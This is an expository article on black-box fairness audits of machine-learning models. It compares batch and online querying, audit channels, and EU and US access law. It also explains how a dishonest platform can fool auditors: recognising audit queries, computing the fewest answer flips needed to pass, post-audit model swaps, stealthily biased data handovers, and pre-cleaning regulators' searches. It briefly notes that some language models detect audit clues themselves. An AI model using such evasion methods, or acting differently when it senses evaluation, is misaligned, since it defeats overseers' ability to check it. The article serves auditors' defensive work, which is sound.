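# Batch and online auditing of machine-learning models: when an auditor should send all queries at once

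## What a query audit is and the two ways to send the queries

A query audit is a test of a machine-learning model in which an outside party sends the model inputs and judges it by its outputs. Regulators, journalists, researchers and hired firms run these audits on systems that decide who gets a loan, whose job application goes forward or which posts a social network removes. The law now requires some of these audits. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates bias audits of automated decision systems, and the auditing requirements in the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act.

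The platform is the company or public body that runs the model and controls its answers. The auditor is the outsider who asks the questions. The auditor can send them all at once (batch) or over time (online), perhaps using earlier answers to choose later questions. The timing affects how easily a dishonest platform can cheat and how much the auditor learns from a given number of questions. Most of the confusion about batch and online auditing comes from mixing up these two effects.

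### What the auditor sees and measures

Outside auditors rarely get to read a platform's code, training data or model weights, and a black-box audit doesn't require them to. In *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, a doctoral thesis on deceptive model providers, Godinot defines a black-box audit as one in which the auditor has only query access to the model's raw predictions. The auditor picks an input, sends it, and gets the prediction back. This is better than reading logs of what other people asked, because the auditor chooses the inputs.

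The audit set is the set of inputs on which the auditor obtains answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The auditor gathers an audit set, queries the platform on every item in it, computes the property being measured from the answers, and passes the platform if the result is within a tolerance fixed beforehand.

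For the property, most of the theory uses demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get the favourable decision. The difference is the parity gap:

parity gap = P(favourable decision | group A) − P(favourable decision | group B)

The auditor cannot observe these probabilities, so it estimates each one as the share of favourable answers among that group's members in the audit set. The platform passes if the estimated gap, ignoring its sign, is no larger than the tolerance.

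A lender uses a model to approve or decline loan applications. The auditor sends the model 400 test applicants, 200 from each group, and it approves 120 from group A (60%) and 90 from group B (45%). The gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the lender fails. It would also fail the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's older "four-fifths rule", which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Group B's rate is 75% of group A's.

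The 0.15 is a sample figure. If the 400 are drawn at random from the lender's real applicants, the standard error is about 0.05, so the gap among all applicants could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25. Yan and Zhang (2022) note in *Active Fairness Auditing* that random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate the gap to within ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many queries. Much of the interest in choosing queries more cleverly comes from the hope of improving on that rate.

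Parity is popular partly because the auditor can measure it without knowing the right answers. Other fairness measures, such as equalised odds, compare the groups among people with the same true outcome, so an auditor of a lender would have to know who would have repaid. But because parity depends only on the decisions, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call it the easiest measure for a platform to manipulate. The lender can lower its gap by reporting a few more approvals in group B, whether or not those applicants are creditworthy.

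### Batch and online auditing

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also contrast batch and online auditing. They assume that the platform receives all the audit queries at once and can recognise every one of them. In practice, they say, auditors usually send queries one by one, by scraping a website or through an API (a programming interface). They present their setting as a worst-case analysis because a platform that knows all the queries before answering can manipulate the audit more easily, and an auditor who sends them all at once cannot use the answers to choose later queries.

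In batch auditing, the platform receives every query before it has to answer any. In online auditing, the queries arrive over time, and the platform answers each before it sees the next. In a batch audit, the lender can work out that honest answers would produce a gap of 0.15, then look for the fewest answers it could change to bring the gap down to 0.05 (twenty would be enough) before replying. Online, it has to answer for applicant 37 without knowing how many applicants from each group are still to come, or which of them will be borderline cases where a false answer looks natural.

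All of this assumes that the platform recognises the audit. If the lender cannot tell test applicants from real ones, it cannot give them special answers, however the queries are timed. The assumption is often realistic because, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. But it may well not hold for an unannounced audit through the public website.

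### What the platform has seen, and whether the auditor adapts

The distinction between batch and online auditing combines a fact about the platform with a fact about the auditor. The platform's answer to the i-th of n queries can depend on all n queries in a batch, but only on the first i queries online.

Yan and Zhang define an adaptive audit as a sequence of functions. The function for step i takes the first i − 1 queries and their answers and outputs the next query, and a final function estimates the gap from all the queries and answers. If the functions ignore the answers, the audit is not adaptive, and the auditor could have written the whole list of queries in advance. As Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), most published black-box audits of web platforms are non-adaptive. So a common kind of audit, a script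 that works through a fixed list against a live website, is online but not adaptive.

Four schedules cover most of what an auditor might do.

| Schedule | In the lender example | Queries the platform has seen when it answers | Answers the auditor can use to choose a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | All 400 applications sent together | All 400 | None |
| Fixed list, sent slowly | The same 400, one at a time over a month | Those sent so far | None |
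| A few rounds | Four rounds of 100 | The current round and all earlier ones | Those from earlier rounds |
| Full adaptation | Each application written after the previous answer | Those sent so far | All answers so far |

An adaptive audit can't be sent as a single batch, because the auditor needs earlier answers to choose later queries. A fixed list, however, can be sent either as a batch or one query at a time, and the second option helps separate two effects. Sending the list one query at a time prevents the platform from seeing later queries before it answers earlier ones, but gives the auditor no new way to choose queries. Full adaptation lets the auditor choose each query based on earlier answers, while the platform still sees the same amount at each step. If an adaptive audit does better than a batch, either change could be responsible.

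Sending queries in rounds falls between the batch and online methods on both axes, and the auditor doesn't have to adapt between rounds. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a group of auditors who work through fixed query sets in rounds, normally 300 queries each per round, and pool the results. To defend against fake auditors who send invented counts to the honest ones, the method compares what each source has reported over time, so it needs several rounds of history. In one test, the defended audit was fooled in at most 15% of runs with rounds of up to 2,000 queries, but in 40% with rounds of 3,000, which left only about six rounds. The platform itself doesn't cheat in this study, so the numbers don't carry over to the lender. They are still some evidence that a record spread over several rounds can be useful even when nobody uses it to choose queries.

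A platform may be able to guess queries before it receives them, for instance because the auditor took them from a public dataset or keeps using the same ones. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a searchable archive of advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators' searches arrived over time, so formally the exercise was online. But as long as the regulators kept to familiar keywords, Meta could prepare much as if it had received all the queries in advance.

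### False answers and the post-audit swap

A platform can cheat while it answers the auditor's queries or afterwards. Godinot calls an audit manipulated if there is some input on which the auditor's view of the model differs from the users' view. The lender manipulates the audit if it tells the auditor "approved" for an applicant whom its working model would decline. Its real customers notice nothing because the decisions they receive stay the same. Researchers also call this fairwashing when the aim is to hide unfairness.

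In the post-audit swap that Yan and Zhang describe, a company answers every query truthfully and later replaces its model with a more profitable one. The new model only has to agree with the old one on the audit set, since otherwise the auditor could send the same queries again and notice the change. It may decide differently on any other input.

How much room this leaves depends on how flexible the platform's models are. Suppose group A has 400 people, the auditor has queried 200 of them and found 120 approvals, and the lender can find a model to fit any pattern of decisions. The lender could decline the other 200, for a group approval rate of 30%, or approve them all, for a rate of 80%, and still reproduce every audited answer. This adapts an example Yan and Zhang use to show that an estimate can be accurate on the day of the audit and guarantee very little afterwards.

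Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen error for every model the platform could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers. To check this, the auditor has to know the hypothesis class, which is the set of models the platform could be running, such as all linear classifiers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, find the requirement too strict for general use. Platforms have honest reasons to change a model, for example when markets shift. But the audit set that Yan and Zhang's approach needs nearly determines the entire model, so a platform that had to preserve all those answers could hardly update anything.

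The risk from false answers depends on how much the platform can foresee when it replies, while the risk from a model swap depends only on which queries and answers are on record at the end. The same 400 truthful answers constrain the lender's next model equally whether the auditor collected them in an afternoon or over a month, so sending a fixed list slowly doesn't help against a swap. Adapting the queries to earlier answers might help, if it leads the auditor to a more revealing set.

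### What the work on adaptive audits assumes

The main papers on adaptive auditing support the conclusion that adaptive audits are harder to game, but only when the platform answers honestly and changes its model after the audit. In Yan and Zhang's set-up, the auditor sends an input and receives the true model's output. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues make the assumption explicit: the API returns the model's actual outputs, the platform cannot alter them directly, and it may change its model only after the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a platform that lies while it answers, but they study it in a batch audit. When they mention that online auditors can guide their questions, they cite the same two papers as examples, both of which assume honest answers. Combining the two lines of work therefore doesn't give a result about an adaptive auditor facing a lying platform.

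Yan and Zhang's adaptive algorithm keeps only the models that fit every answer so far, so a single false answer rules out the lender's real model. The algorithm then chooses its remaining queries as if that model were impossible. Worse, the lender could prepare a second, fairer model from the same class and answer every query from it. The auditor would then get an accurate estimate, with a valid guarantee, for a model the lender never uses on customers. To do this, the lender must recognise the auditor, but it doesn't need to see any queries in advance.

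A recent exception is the paper on bias probes, where Ajarra and Basu let the platform lie during an adaptive audit. Their auditor asks the platform to compare people from different groups, repeats each question with similar people and takes the most common answer. In a test on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, they let the platform attack with probability 0.40, and the estimation error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The error of Yan and Zhang's method rose more, from 0.03 to 0.05, under a much weaker attack capped at 0.12. This is evidence that an adaptive audit can stay accurate despite some lying. However, the guarantee requires the chance of a false answer to stay below one half on every query, regardless of what came before. A lender that picks out particular applicants and lies about them every time breaks that condition, even if it lies about very few people overall.

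Extra time can also help the platform being audited. Burnat and Davidson (2026) study continuous audits, in which a platform reports on itself over many rounds, and list ways to cheat that a one-off test doesn't allow: reporting outcomes late, letting reports drift within the range that noise could explain, taking advantage of people dropping out of the sample, and choosing among ambiguous definitions of the metric.

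## Choosing a channel: audit APIs, public APIs, scraping and data handovers

The channel an auditor uses to reach a model often determines whether it can send all its queries at once. Some channels accept a whole file of queries, others accept one query at a time, and in a data handover the auditor sends no queries. The channel also affects whether the platform can detect the audit.

| Channel | Batch or online | Volume and cost | How close to what users get | What gives the auditor away |
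|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research or audit API | Either | High, up to a quota; needs approval | Varies, sometimes poor | Credentials |
| Ordinary public API | Usually online | High; the auditor pays per request | Same as other API customers | Account, payment details, odd inputs |
| Commercial batch endpoint | Batch | Very high; cheaper per request | Same, if the same model answers | Account, contents of the file |
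| Scraping the website | Online | Usually low; bots need upkeep | Close, for public pages | Network address, robotic timing |
| Test accounts | Online | Very low; hours of work per account | Close, for one invented user | Sign-up details, odd behaviour |
| Data donated by users | Neither; the answers already exist | Depends on volunteers | Close, for those who volunteer | Little, until the auditor looks up details |
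| Data handover | One batch, which the platform selects | High; a single exchange | As close as the platform makes it | The platform prepares the data |

Most of the evidence on how these channels perform comes from social networks, where researchers retrieve posts, whereas a lender's audit API would return decisions on applicants. The evidence is still relevant to the lender because it shows how much the data from an official interface can differ from what users see, even when nobody has shown that the platform meant to deceive.

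### Research and audit APIs

A platform builds a research API for approved outsiders and an audit API for a regulator. An auditor can run a batch or an online audit through either. The platform issues the credentials for both, so it knows who sent each request.

TikTok launched a research API in 2023. It allows 1,000 requests a day and returns up to 100 records per request, or at most 100,000 records a day. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the research interfaces of TikTok and Meta and found limits as low as about 1,000 requests a week. The lender audit of 400 applicants would fit within that limit, but cutting its sampling error to a tenth would take about 40,000 applicants. At one applicant per request, the quota would force the auditor to spread the queries over 40 weeks.

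The non-profit AI Forensics ran into TikTok's quota when it tested how complete the API was. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, started with about 260,000 video links that TikTok users had donated. The API initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The researchers scraped TikTok's website and found that 62.7% of the missing videos were still public. About 36% were private or no longer existed, so the API was right to omit them.

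Part of the trouble came from batching. The researchers had requested videos in groups of 100, the largest size the API accepts. If a group contained a video that was no longer public, the API sometimes left out public videos in that group too. The researchers recovered around 12,000 videos by requesting them in new groups, then requested the remaining 32,000 or so one at a time. In groups of 100, those 32,000 would take 320 requests, about a third of a day's quota. Requesting them individually takes 32 days, or 64 days to try each video on two consecutive days, as the researchers wanted.

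The way the researchers grouped their queries changed the answers, possibly for reasons unrelated to cheating. An auditor who groups queries should resend a random sample of them individually. If the answers differ, the cause could be a bug or cheating, and the auditor should find out which before calculating a parity gap.

About one in eight of the original 260,000 videos was public but missing from the API. Almost 10,000 of the missing videos were advertisements. Others came from accounts in Canada, which TikTok's documentation says the API excludes, and 32 were TikTok's own videos, including one in which its chief executive responded to a proposed US ban. TikTok's team agreed to meet about the findings but had given no public explanation when the report came out.

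Other researchers found wrong values as well as missing ones. In *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025), two teams with separate access accounts, one studying tobacco and the other elections, compared the API with TikTok's website. In data from before July 2024, the API's view counts were often too low by several orders of magnitude. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues report that TikTok appeared to fix this in September 2024, after researchers had used the API to study that year's European elections. In an earlier test, described in *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2024) expected more than a million videos and received 577,517. Private and deleted videos may explain part of that shortfall.

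These faults make manipulation harder to spot, because an auditor who is used to unexplained gaps won't find another one suspicious. They aren't evidence of fairwashing themselves, since they affect many researchers at once and don't obviously make TikTok look better.

TikTok can watch researchers outside universities even more closely, because it requires them to work in a computing environment that it runs. It can monitor the whole analysis there, and its employees check larger queries before releasing the results. A platform in that position sees every query before it answers, as in a batch audit, and can also see what the researcher is trying to calculate.

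### Public APIs and batch endpoints

Some platforms offer free or paid access to their models through a public API. An auditor can open an account like any other customer and send queries one at a time, so this channel suits online and adaptive audits, though it also works for a fixed list of queries. The platform sees the auditor's account, payment method and inputs, but these look much like any other customer's unless the inputs are strange.

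A public API gives the auditor the same answers that paying customers get. That is what an auditor wants if the harm occurs in products built on the API, but it is less useful if the platform runs a different version for its own website. For example, a lender might give brokers an API and apply an extra rule to people who apply directly, so the auditor should submit some of the same applications both ways. The auditor can also use the public API to get the true answers for canaries, which are queries it includes in an official audit already knowing the correct answers.

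Auditors can largely no longer use public APIs to study social networks. Bekavac and Mayer describe how many platforms have restricted or closed these APIs, which is partly why research APIs now matter so much. The main exception is language models, which are still available through public APIs.

Several language-model companies also offer batch endpoints, which take a file of requests and return the answers later. OpenAI launched one in April 2024 and Anthropic in October, both at half the normal price for customers willing to wait up to 24 hours. This saves considerable money on a large test whose queries are fixed in advance.

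An audit through a batch endpoint is strictly a batch audit, but this matters only if the provider looks at the file. Ordinary customers also upload large files, to label documents or translate product listings, so size alone doesn't identify the sender as an auditor, though a file of 400 loan applicants who differ only in their ethnic group probably does. An auditor who wants the batch discount but worries about being identified can split the queries among several files sent on different days, so that the audit runs in rounds instead of a single batch.

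### Scraping and test accounts

Scraping means using a program to collect what a website shows its visitors. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares an auditor who scrapes to a mystery shopper, because the auditor poses as an ordinary user to check whether the platform treats users as its official API suggests. The paper also notes that scraping bots must be adapted to each website and behave enough like people to escape detection, which usually means sending few queries. It adds that the bots collect only public data, which may have little to do with the property under audit. For example, a bank's public web pages won't show its approval rate by ethnic group.

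*WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) compared the volume of data collected through TikTok's research API and through scrapers, including Apify, a commercial service. The researchers ran the same searches through each for 30 days in August 2025, aiming for 600,000 results for each type of search. For hashtags, the API returned 442,000 videos and Apify 10,000. For keywords, the API returned 419,000 and Apify 3,000. But Apify collected more comments than the API, 360,000 compared with 233,000.

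For hashtags and keywords, the API and Apify had no videos in common. The API listed the newest matches first, so one keyword search for "fyp" (short for TikTok's "For You" page) covered only six minutes of uploads. Apify collected the videos shown on TikTok's search pages, which were much more popular and went back years. Jeon and colleagues point out that nobody outside TikTok can say which set better represents the whole platform. But if the auditor wants to know what people see when they search, the scraped set is more relevant, at least for visitors who haven't logged in.

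This result means that a mystery-shopper check can't treat every mismatch between a platform's API and its website as manipulation. On TikTok, a hashtag search can produce a complete mismatch with no sign of manipulation, and even requests for specific videos fail for Canadian accounts and advertisements. An auditor therefore has to know how much the two channels differ when the platform is honest before interpreting a discrepancy. The current version of Garcia Bourrée and Le Merrer's *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* gives the X and TikTok APIs as examples where the API and the website should match exactly, so that any discrepancy would immediately signal intentional manipulation. Its general method, however, allows for imperfect matches.

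Scrapers also break when websites change. Pyktok, a free scraper in the same study, couldn't run hashtag searches because TikTok had changed its page code. An auditor who plans to send a fixed list of queries slowly over several months should expect this at least once, and should save enough of each page to tell a change in the website from a change in the model.

Beyond scraping, an auditor can use test accounts, which researchers call sockpuppets. The auditor creates a user with particular traits, lets the platform build a profile of that user and records what it shows them. Bekavac and Mayer ran two such accounts during elections, one on Instagram from July to November 2024 and one on TikTok in January and February 2025. The accounts mainly engaged with political posts. More than 200 hours of swiping yielded just over 4,000 posts, about 20 an hour.

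The researchers then looked for the same posts in the official research APIs. Up to about half were unavailable, and the APIs left out up to 83% of the contextual information that came with posts in the feed. For a single Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, while Meta's research API provided 100 and its simpler web tool provided 14. We can't estimate from two politically minded accounts how much of TikTok or Instagram as a whole is missing, and both companies have since changed what they make available. But the platforms had recommended these posts, so it is hard to argue that researchers should not see them.

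An auditor can't use a test account to run a batch audit of a personalised feed. Each like or follow changes what the feed shows next, so the order of the actions is part of the test, and the auditor has to wait for each screen. If a lender judges every application separately, the auditor can use each test account to apply as one invented person. The auditor could then submit many applications at once through many accounts, though the lender might notice them.

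### Data donated by users

In a data donation, users give the auditor a record of what the platform showed them or decided about them. The platform produced that output for them before the audit began, when it had no reason to falsify it and no audit queries to prepare for, so the distinction between batch and online auditing barely applies.

With donated data, the auditor can't choose the inputs or test two applicants who differ in only one respect, and the volunteers may not resemble other users. The records may also be out of date. Bekavac and Mayer note that some posts have disappeared by the time researchers collect donated data. If the donation is a file that the platform compiled for the user, the platform still influenced what the auditor receives.

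Auditors who collect donated data may still need the platform's API, even if they hoped to avoid it. The 260,000 links in the AI Forensics study showed which videos people had watched, but not what was in them or who had made them. To get those details, the researchers had to query TikTok's research API under their own credentials, in groups of 100. An auditor who fears manipulation should collect the details with the donation, for example by having the volunteer's browser save each page as it appears.

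### Data handovers

In a data handover, the platform gives the auditor a set of records and the model's decisions on them, and the auditor calculates the parity gap from these. The argument for a handover is that an auditor who sends queries may not know what the platform's customers are like. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The parity gap between men and women was 0.01. When they measured it on the population of another US state instead, the estimate was wrong by about 0.13 on average. With some states' populations, an auditor would have failed this nearly fair model even at a generous tolerance of 0.2.

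Sending more queries doesn't fix this. It reduces the random error, but the estimate still converges to the gap in the wrong population. The error can provably be as large as the statistical distance between the two populations. If that distance is 0.1, the estimated gap can be off by 0.1, however many queries the auditor sends.

In P2NIA ("privacy-preserving non-iterative auditing"), the platform supplies the records, so the auditor doesn't have to find its own. The auditor states how many records it wants and which groups it will compare. The platform then runs its model on some of its own data, disguises the results to protect its customers' privacy, and hands everything over at once.

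The disguise takes one of two forms. The platform can randomly change some of the entries in each column, with a probability that the auditor knows and can correct for. Or it can release synthetic records, which imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. Both satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect what comes out. A parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values protect people better. When the platform changes entries at random, a yes-or-no entry keeps its true value with probability

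e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73% for ε = 1 and over 99.99% for ε = 10.

P2NIA's estimates were much more accurate than those of an ordinary query audit in the main experiments, but those experiments used ε = 10, which barely disguises the data. Accuracy fell as the protection increased. The comparison also gave P2NIA an advantage, because the query auditor generated people by picking each attribute uniformly at random, which no careful auditor would do. The experiment with other states is better evidence that the problem is real.

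A more serious objection is that P2NIA requires the auditor to trust the platform. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out, nothing proves that the decisions in the dataset came from the model, so the platform can change them. Such changes are difficult to detect because the records are synthetic. If the auditor submits one of the synthetic applicants through the lender's website and gets a different decision, that doesn't prove tampering, because the record only imitates the overall pattern and its decision needn't be the one the model would give that applicant.

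The lender can cheat even if every record and every decision is genuine. Suppose it has 2,000 past applicants in each group and approved 60% of group A and 45% of group B. It hands over 400 records, with 105 approvals and 95 refusals from each group, so the approval gap in the handover is zero.

This crude selection contains too many refusals from group A. People the lender refuses tend to have lower incomes, so an auditor who knows the usual incomes in group A might become suspicious. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how to make such a selection harder to detect. Its algorithm fixes the number of approvals and refusals from each group, then picks the records that minimise the Wasserstein distance between the selection and a random sample. This distance measures how far one would have to move the records' features to turn one distribution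 into the other. The calculation takes seconds for a few thousand records.

In one simulation, a lender with a true gap of 0.2 released data on 200 of its 1,000 applicants, and the gap among those 200 was below 0.1. The auditor had a separate sample of 200 people and knew that income was the only feature that mattered apart from group. Even so, with the most favourable choice of approval rate, the auditor's statistical tests flagged the released data only about 5% of the time, as often as they would flag an honest random sample.

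However, the auditor in this experiment had no decisions for its own 200 people, so it could check only whether the released applicants looked typical. Even a few dozen decisions obtained through another channel would help. It also helps if the auditor picks the records, for instance by drawing customer numbers at random from a list, but the auditor then has to make sure that the list is complete.

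Handovers have also failed in more ordinary ways. Godinot and colleagues recall that promised data arrived only after repeated delays, and that errors in shared data undermined published research. During a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, the algorithm changed without notice. A handover is quick for the auditor only if the platform delivers the data on time and the data describes the model in use.

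### Legal access and advance notice

In the EU, the main rights of access come from the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The DSA doesn't require platforms to provide this access through an API. Bekavac and Mayer report that platforms permit scraping, supply data on request or, most often, offer a research API. The DSA also doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible", which leaves platforms room to decide which posts and fields count. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers apply for non-public data through a national regulator. Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to cooperate with the auditor.

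The European Commission has started to enforce these duties. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached Article 40(12) by imposing burdensome procedures on researchers and giving them incomplete or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers and for breaches involving its paid verification badges and advertising archive.

One of the Commission's complaints about X was that its terms forbade eligible researchers to scrape public data. That complaint supports scraping only by researchers who meet the DSA's conditions, including independence from commercial interests, so a commercial audit firm may not qualify. Data-protection law also applies to anyone who collects personal data.

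In the United States, the main issues are anti-hacking law and contracts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles, a federal court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a website's terms of service isn't in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that scraping public pages probably doesn't violate that act either, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn. So a US auditor who scrapes public pages is unlikely to be prosecuted but might still be sued.

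Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to demand access through an API or to the source code. The Commission's request must state its purpose and set a deadline, so the provider knows about the evaluation before it starts.

Whether auditors must give notice therefore depends on the channel. An auditor who needs the platform's cooperation has to ask for it, which gives notice. This covers DSA audits, research APIs, data handovers and the Commission's evaluations. But neither the DSA nor the AI Act contains a general rule that outsiders must warn a platform before they look at its public website. The earlier claim that regulatory practice requires notice is too broad. Godinot and colleagues' statement that regulatory audits are typically declared or easy to detect fits the law better. A regulator can use both routes, and has a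 good reason to look at the website before it announces anything.

### How a platform recognises an audit

If an auditor gives no notice and uses no special credentials, the platform has to infer who is sending the queries. The network address is an obvious clue if they come from a university or a regulator's office. Auditors can rotate addresses and imitate human browsing, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* suggests, but this makes identification harder, not impossible.

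Timing can also reveal an auditor. The TikTok comparison by Jeon and colleagues began at midnight UTC every day and repeated the same searches in a ten-day cycle. Such regularity is good scientific practice, and there is no sign that TikTok took advantage of it, but a platform looking for auditors could easily detect it. An auditor can vary the query times at random while keeping the same average rate, though this makes the comparison somewhat less tidy.

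The inputs may be the hardest clue to remove when an auditor wants to hide that its queries are an audit. If the auditor picks each attribute separately, it will produce implausible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in one job. Matched pairs of applicants who differ only in their group are excellent for measuring discrimination, but they are easy to recognise when they arrive together. An online auditor can send the two halves of a pair weeks apart, with other queries in between, whereas a platform that receives a batch can sort the file and find the pairs. Some language models detect such clues without any help from the company that runs them, which is a separate problem.

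A platform can treat a user as an auditor without being certain that they are one. But a lender that gives favourable answers to anyone who might be an auditor will also approve some real applicants whom it would rather decline. If auditors are rare and the clues to their identity are weak, those mistakes could cost the lender more than the audit would. The clues matter most when they are reliable enough that the lender suspects few applicants.

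A platform can prepare for an audit without identifying any individual auditor, as Meta did when it cleaned up the Ad Library searches that Japanese regulators relied on. Reuters reported this from internal Meta documents, in an article that Carrier Management (2025) republished on 31 December. In 2024, Meta's staff took the terms that Japanese users of the library most often used to find scam ads and searched for them repeatedly to clean up the results. According to one memo, these searches found fewer than 100 ads in the final week and none in the last four days. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries to mimic what regulators there might search for.

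Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this wasn't misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by half over the past year. If the ads were gone for everyone, regulators and users saw the same thing, and Meta wasn't giving false answers in the sense that fairness researchers study. Scraping Facebook for the same ads would have turned up no discrepancy. But the familiar keywords were no longer a fair sample of all the others. To find that out, regulators would have had to search for terms Meta didn't expect, or ask users which ads they had seen.

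Meta also changed the library so that a new search triggered another round of enforcement checks on the ads it returned. An auditor's query to such a system can therefore cause evidence to be removed. A regulator that repeats a search a week later to confirm a finding may see fewer violating ads because of the first search, so it has to save all the results the first time.

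## What a platform can do with a batch it has recognised

A platform that knows a batch comes from an auditor can run its real model on the whole file, work out what the auditor would find, and change some of the answers before replying. Each changed answer is called a flip. In an audit of the parity gap, a platform usually needs few flips to pass. An auditor with nothing else to compare the answers with can't detect the flips, however many queries it sends.

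### The minimum number of flips

Changing one decision in a group of n people moves that group's approval rate by 1/n and leaves the other group's rate alone. One flip therefore moves the parity gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. To bring a gap d down to the tolerance ε, the platform needs at least

m = ⌈(|d| − ε) × n_min⌉

flips, where the brackets mean rounding up. Godinot and colleagues prove this as a lower bound in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits*. A platform that can change any answer it likes will nearly always achieve it. The smaller group always contains enough decisions to flip, and the rounding can cause trouble only if the tolerance is below half of 1/n_min, which is 0.0025 for a group of 200.

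The lender's honest gap is 0.15 and the tolerance is 0.05, so it has to close a gap of 0.10. With 200 applicants in each group, that takes 0.10 × 200 = 20 flips. It could approve 20 more people from group B, which raises that group's rate from 45% to 55%, against 60% for group A. It could also refuse 20 more people from group A, or split the flips between the groups. In each case, it lies about 5% of the 400 applicants. Godinot and colleagues point out that hiding a disparity of 0.01 in a balanced file of this size takes only two flips. The proportion is the same in a larger file, so with 4,000 applicants the lender would need 200 flips.

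Seeing the whole file also lets the dishonest lender adjust its answers to those exact applicants, so it is certain to pass. An honest competitor that treats both groups identically and approves about half of each can still fail by chance. With 200 applicants per group, its measured gap would exceed 0.05 about 30% of the time.

For other metrics, the platform has to work out how much one flip can change the result. The four-fifths rule requires a ratio of at least 80%, and the lender's approvals stand at 90 to 120, or 75%. Six more approvals in group B make it 96 to 120, exactly 80%, so six flips are enough.

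Real audit results are often this close to the pass mark. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how numerical precision affects fairness audits, estimated how many flips each result was from the pass mark. Of 60 verdicts on models for tabular data, 3 were within one flip, 9 within five and 14 within ten. The study isn't about cheating, and its figures are approximations that don't guarantee a suitable set of flips exists. Still, they suggest that a few false answers could change the verdict in a fair number of audits.

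### Why unequal groups make cheating cheaper

Suppose the auditor draws 360 applicants from group A and only 40 from group B, and the lender still approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. The gap is still 0.15, but each decision in group B now moves it by 2.5 percentage points. To cut the gap by 0.10, the lender needs to flip only 0.10 × 40 = 4 decisions in group B, or 1% of the file.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formula to three datasets, which cover credit-card defaults, reoffending (COMPAS) and hateful posts on Twitter (HateDay). In each case they assumed that the platform wanted to hide half of its gap.

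| Dataset | Groups compared by | Answers in audit | Smaller group | Honest gap | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | Gender | 6,750 | 2,675 | 0.028 | 38 |
| Credit-card default | Education | 6,750 | 1,209 | 0.044 | 27 |
| COMPAS | Race | 1,389 | 473 | 0.164 | 39 |
| COMPAS | Gender | 1,389 | 264 | 0.148 | 20 |
| HateDay | Language | 18,225 | 1,519 | 0.008 | 7 |

The two COMPAS rows show the effect of group size most clearly. The files are equally long and the gaps are similar, but the platform needs about half as many flips for gender because the smaller group is about half as large as in the other row. In HateDay, seven flips are enough in a file of more than 18,000 answers, partly because the platform had only a tiny gap to hide.

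For a file of a given length, cheating is hardest when the auditor draws the same number of people from each group. This doesn't bias the parity gap, which compares the rates calculated within each group, as long as the auditor samples fairly within each group.

### Fairness repair as a manipulation tool

The lender can use the formula to work out how many answers to change, but not which ones. It wants its false answers to look plausible, but it doesn't know exactly what the auditor will find plausible. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that the lender does best to rely on its own model. The lender trained that model to be accurate, so the honest answers should look reasonable, and answers close to them should too. Each extra answer the lender changes is also one more that the auditor might be able to check, for instance with a canary.

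They therefore define the best manipulation as the fair set of answers closest to the honest one:

h_m = the h in F that minimises d(h, h_p)

Here h_p is the model that serves ordinary users, F is the set of models that count as fair, and d measures how much two models disagree. Geometrically, the platform projects h_p onto F.

This strategy is sensible for a platform that knows little about the auditor, but it isn't always the best. If the lender's model wrongly refused some creditworthy people in group B, approving them makes its answers more accurate as well as fairer. A lender that knows where its model is wrong might prefer 25 flips that correct errors to 20 that create new ones.

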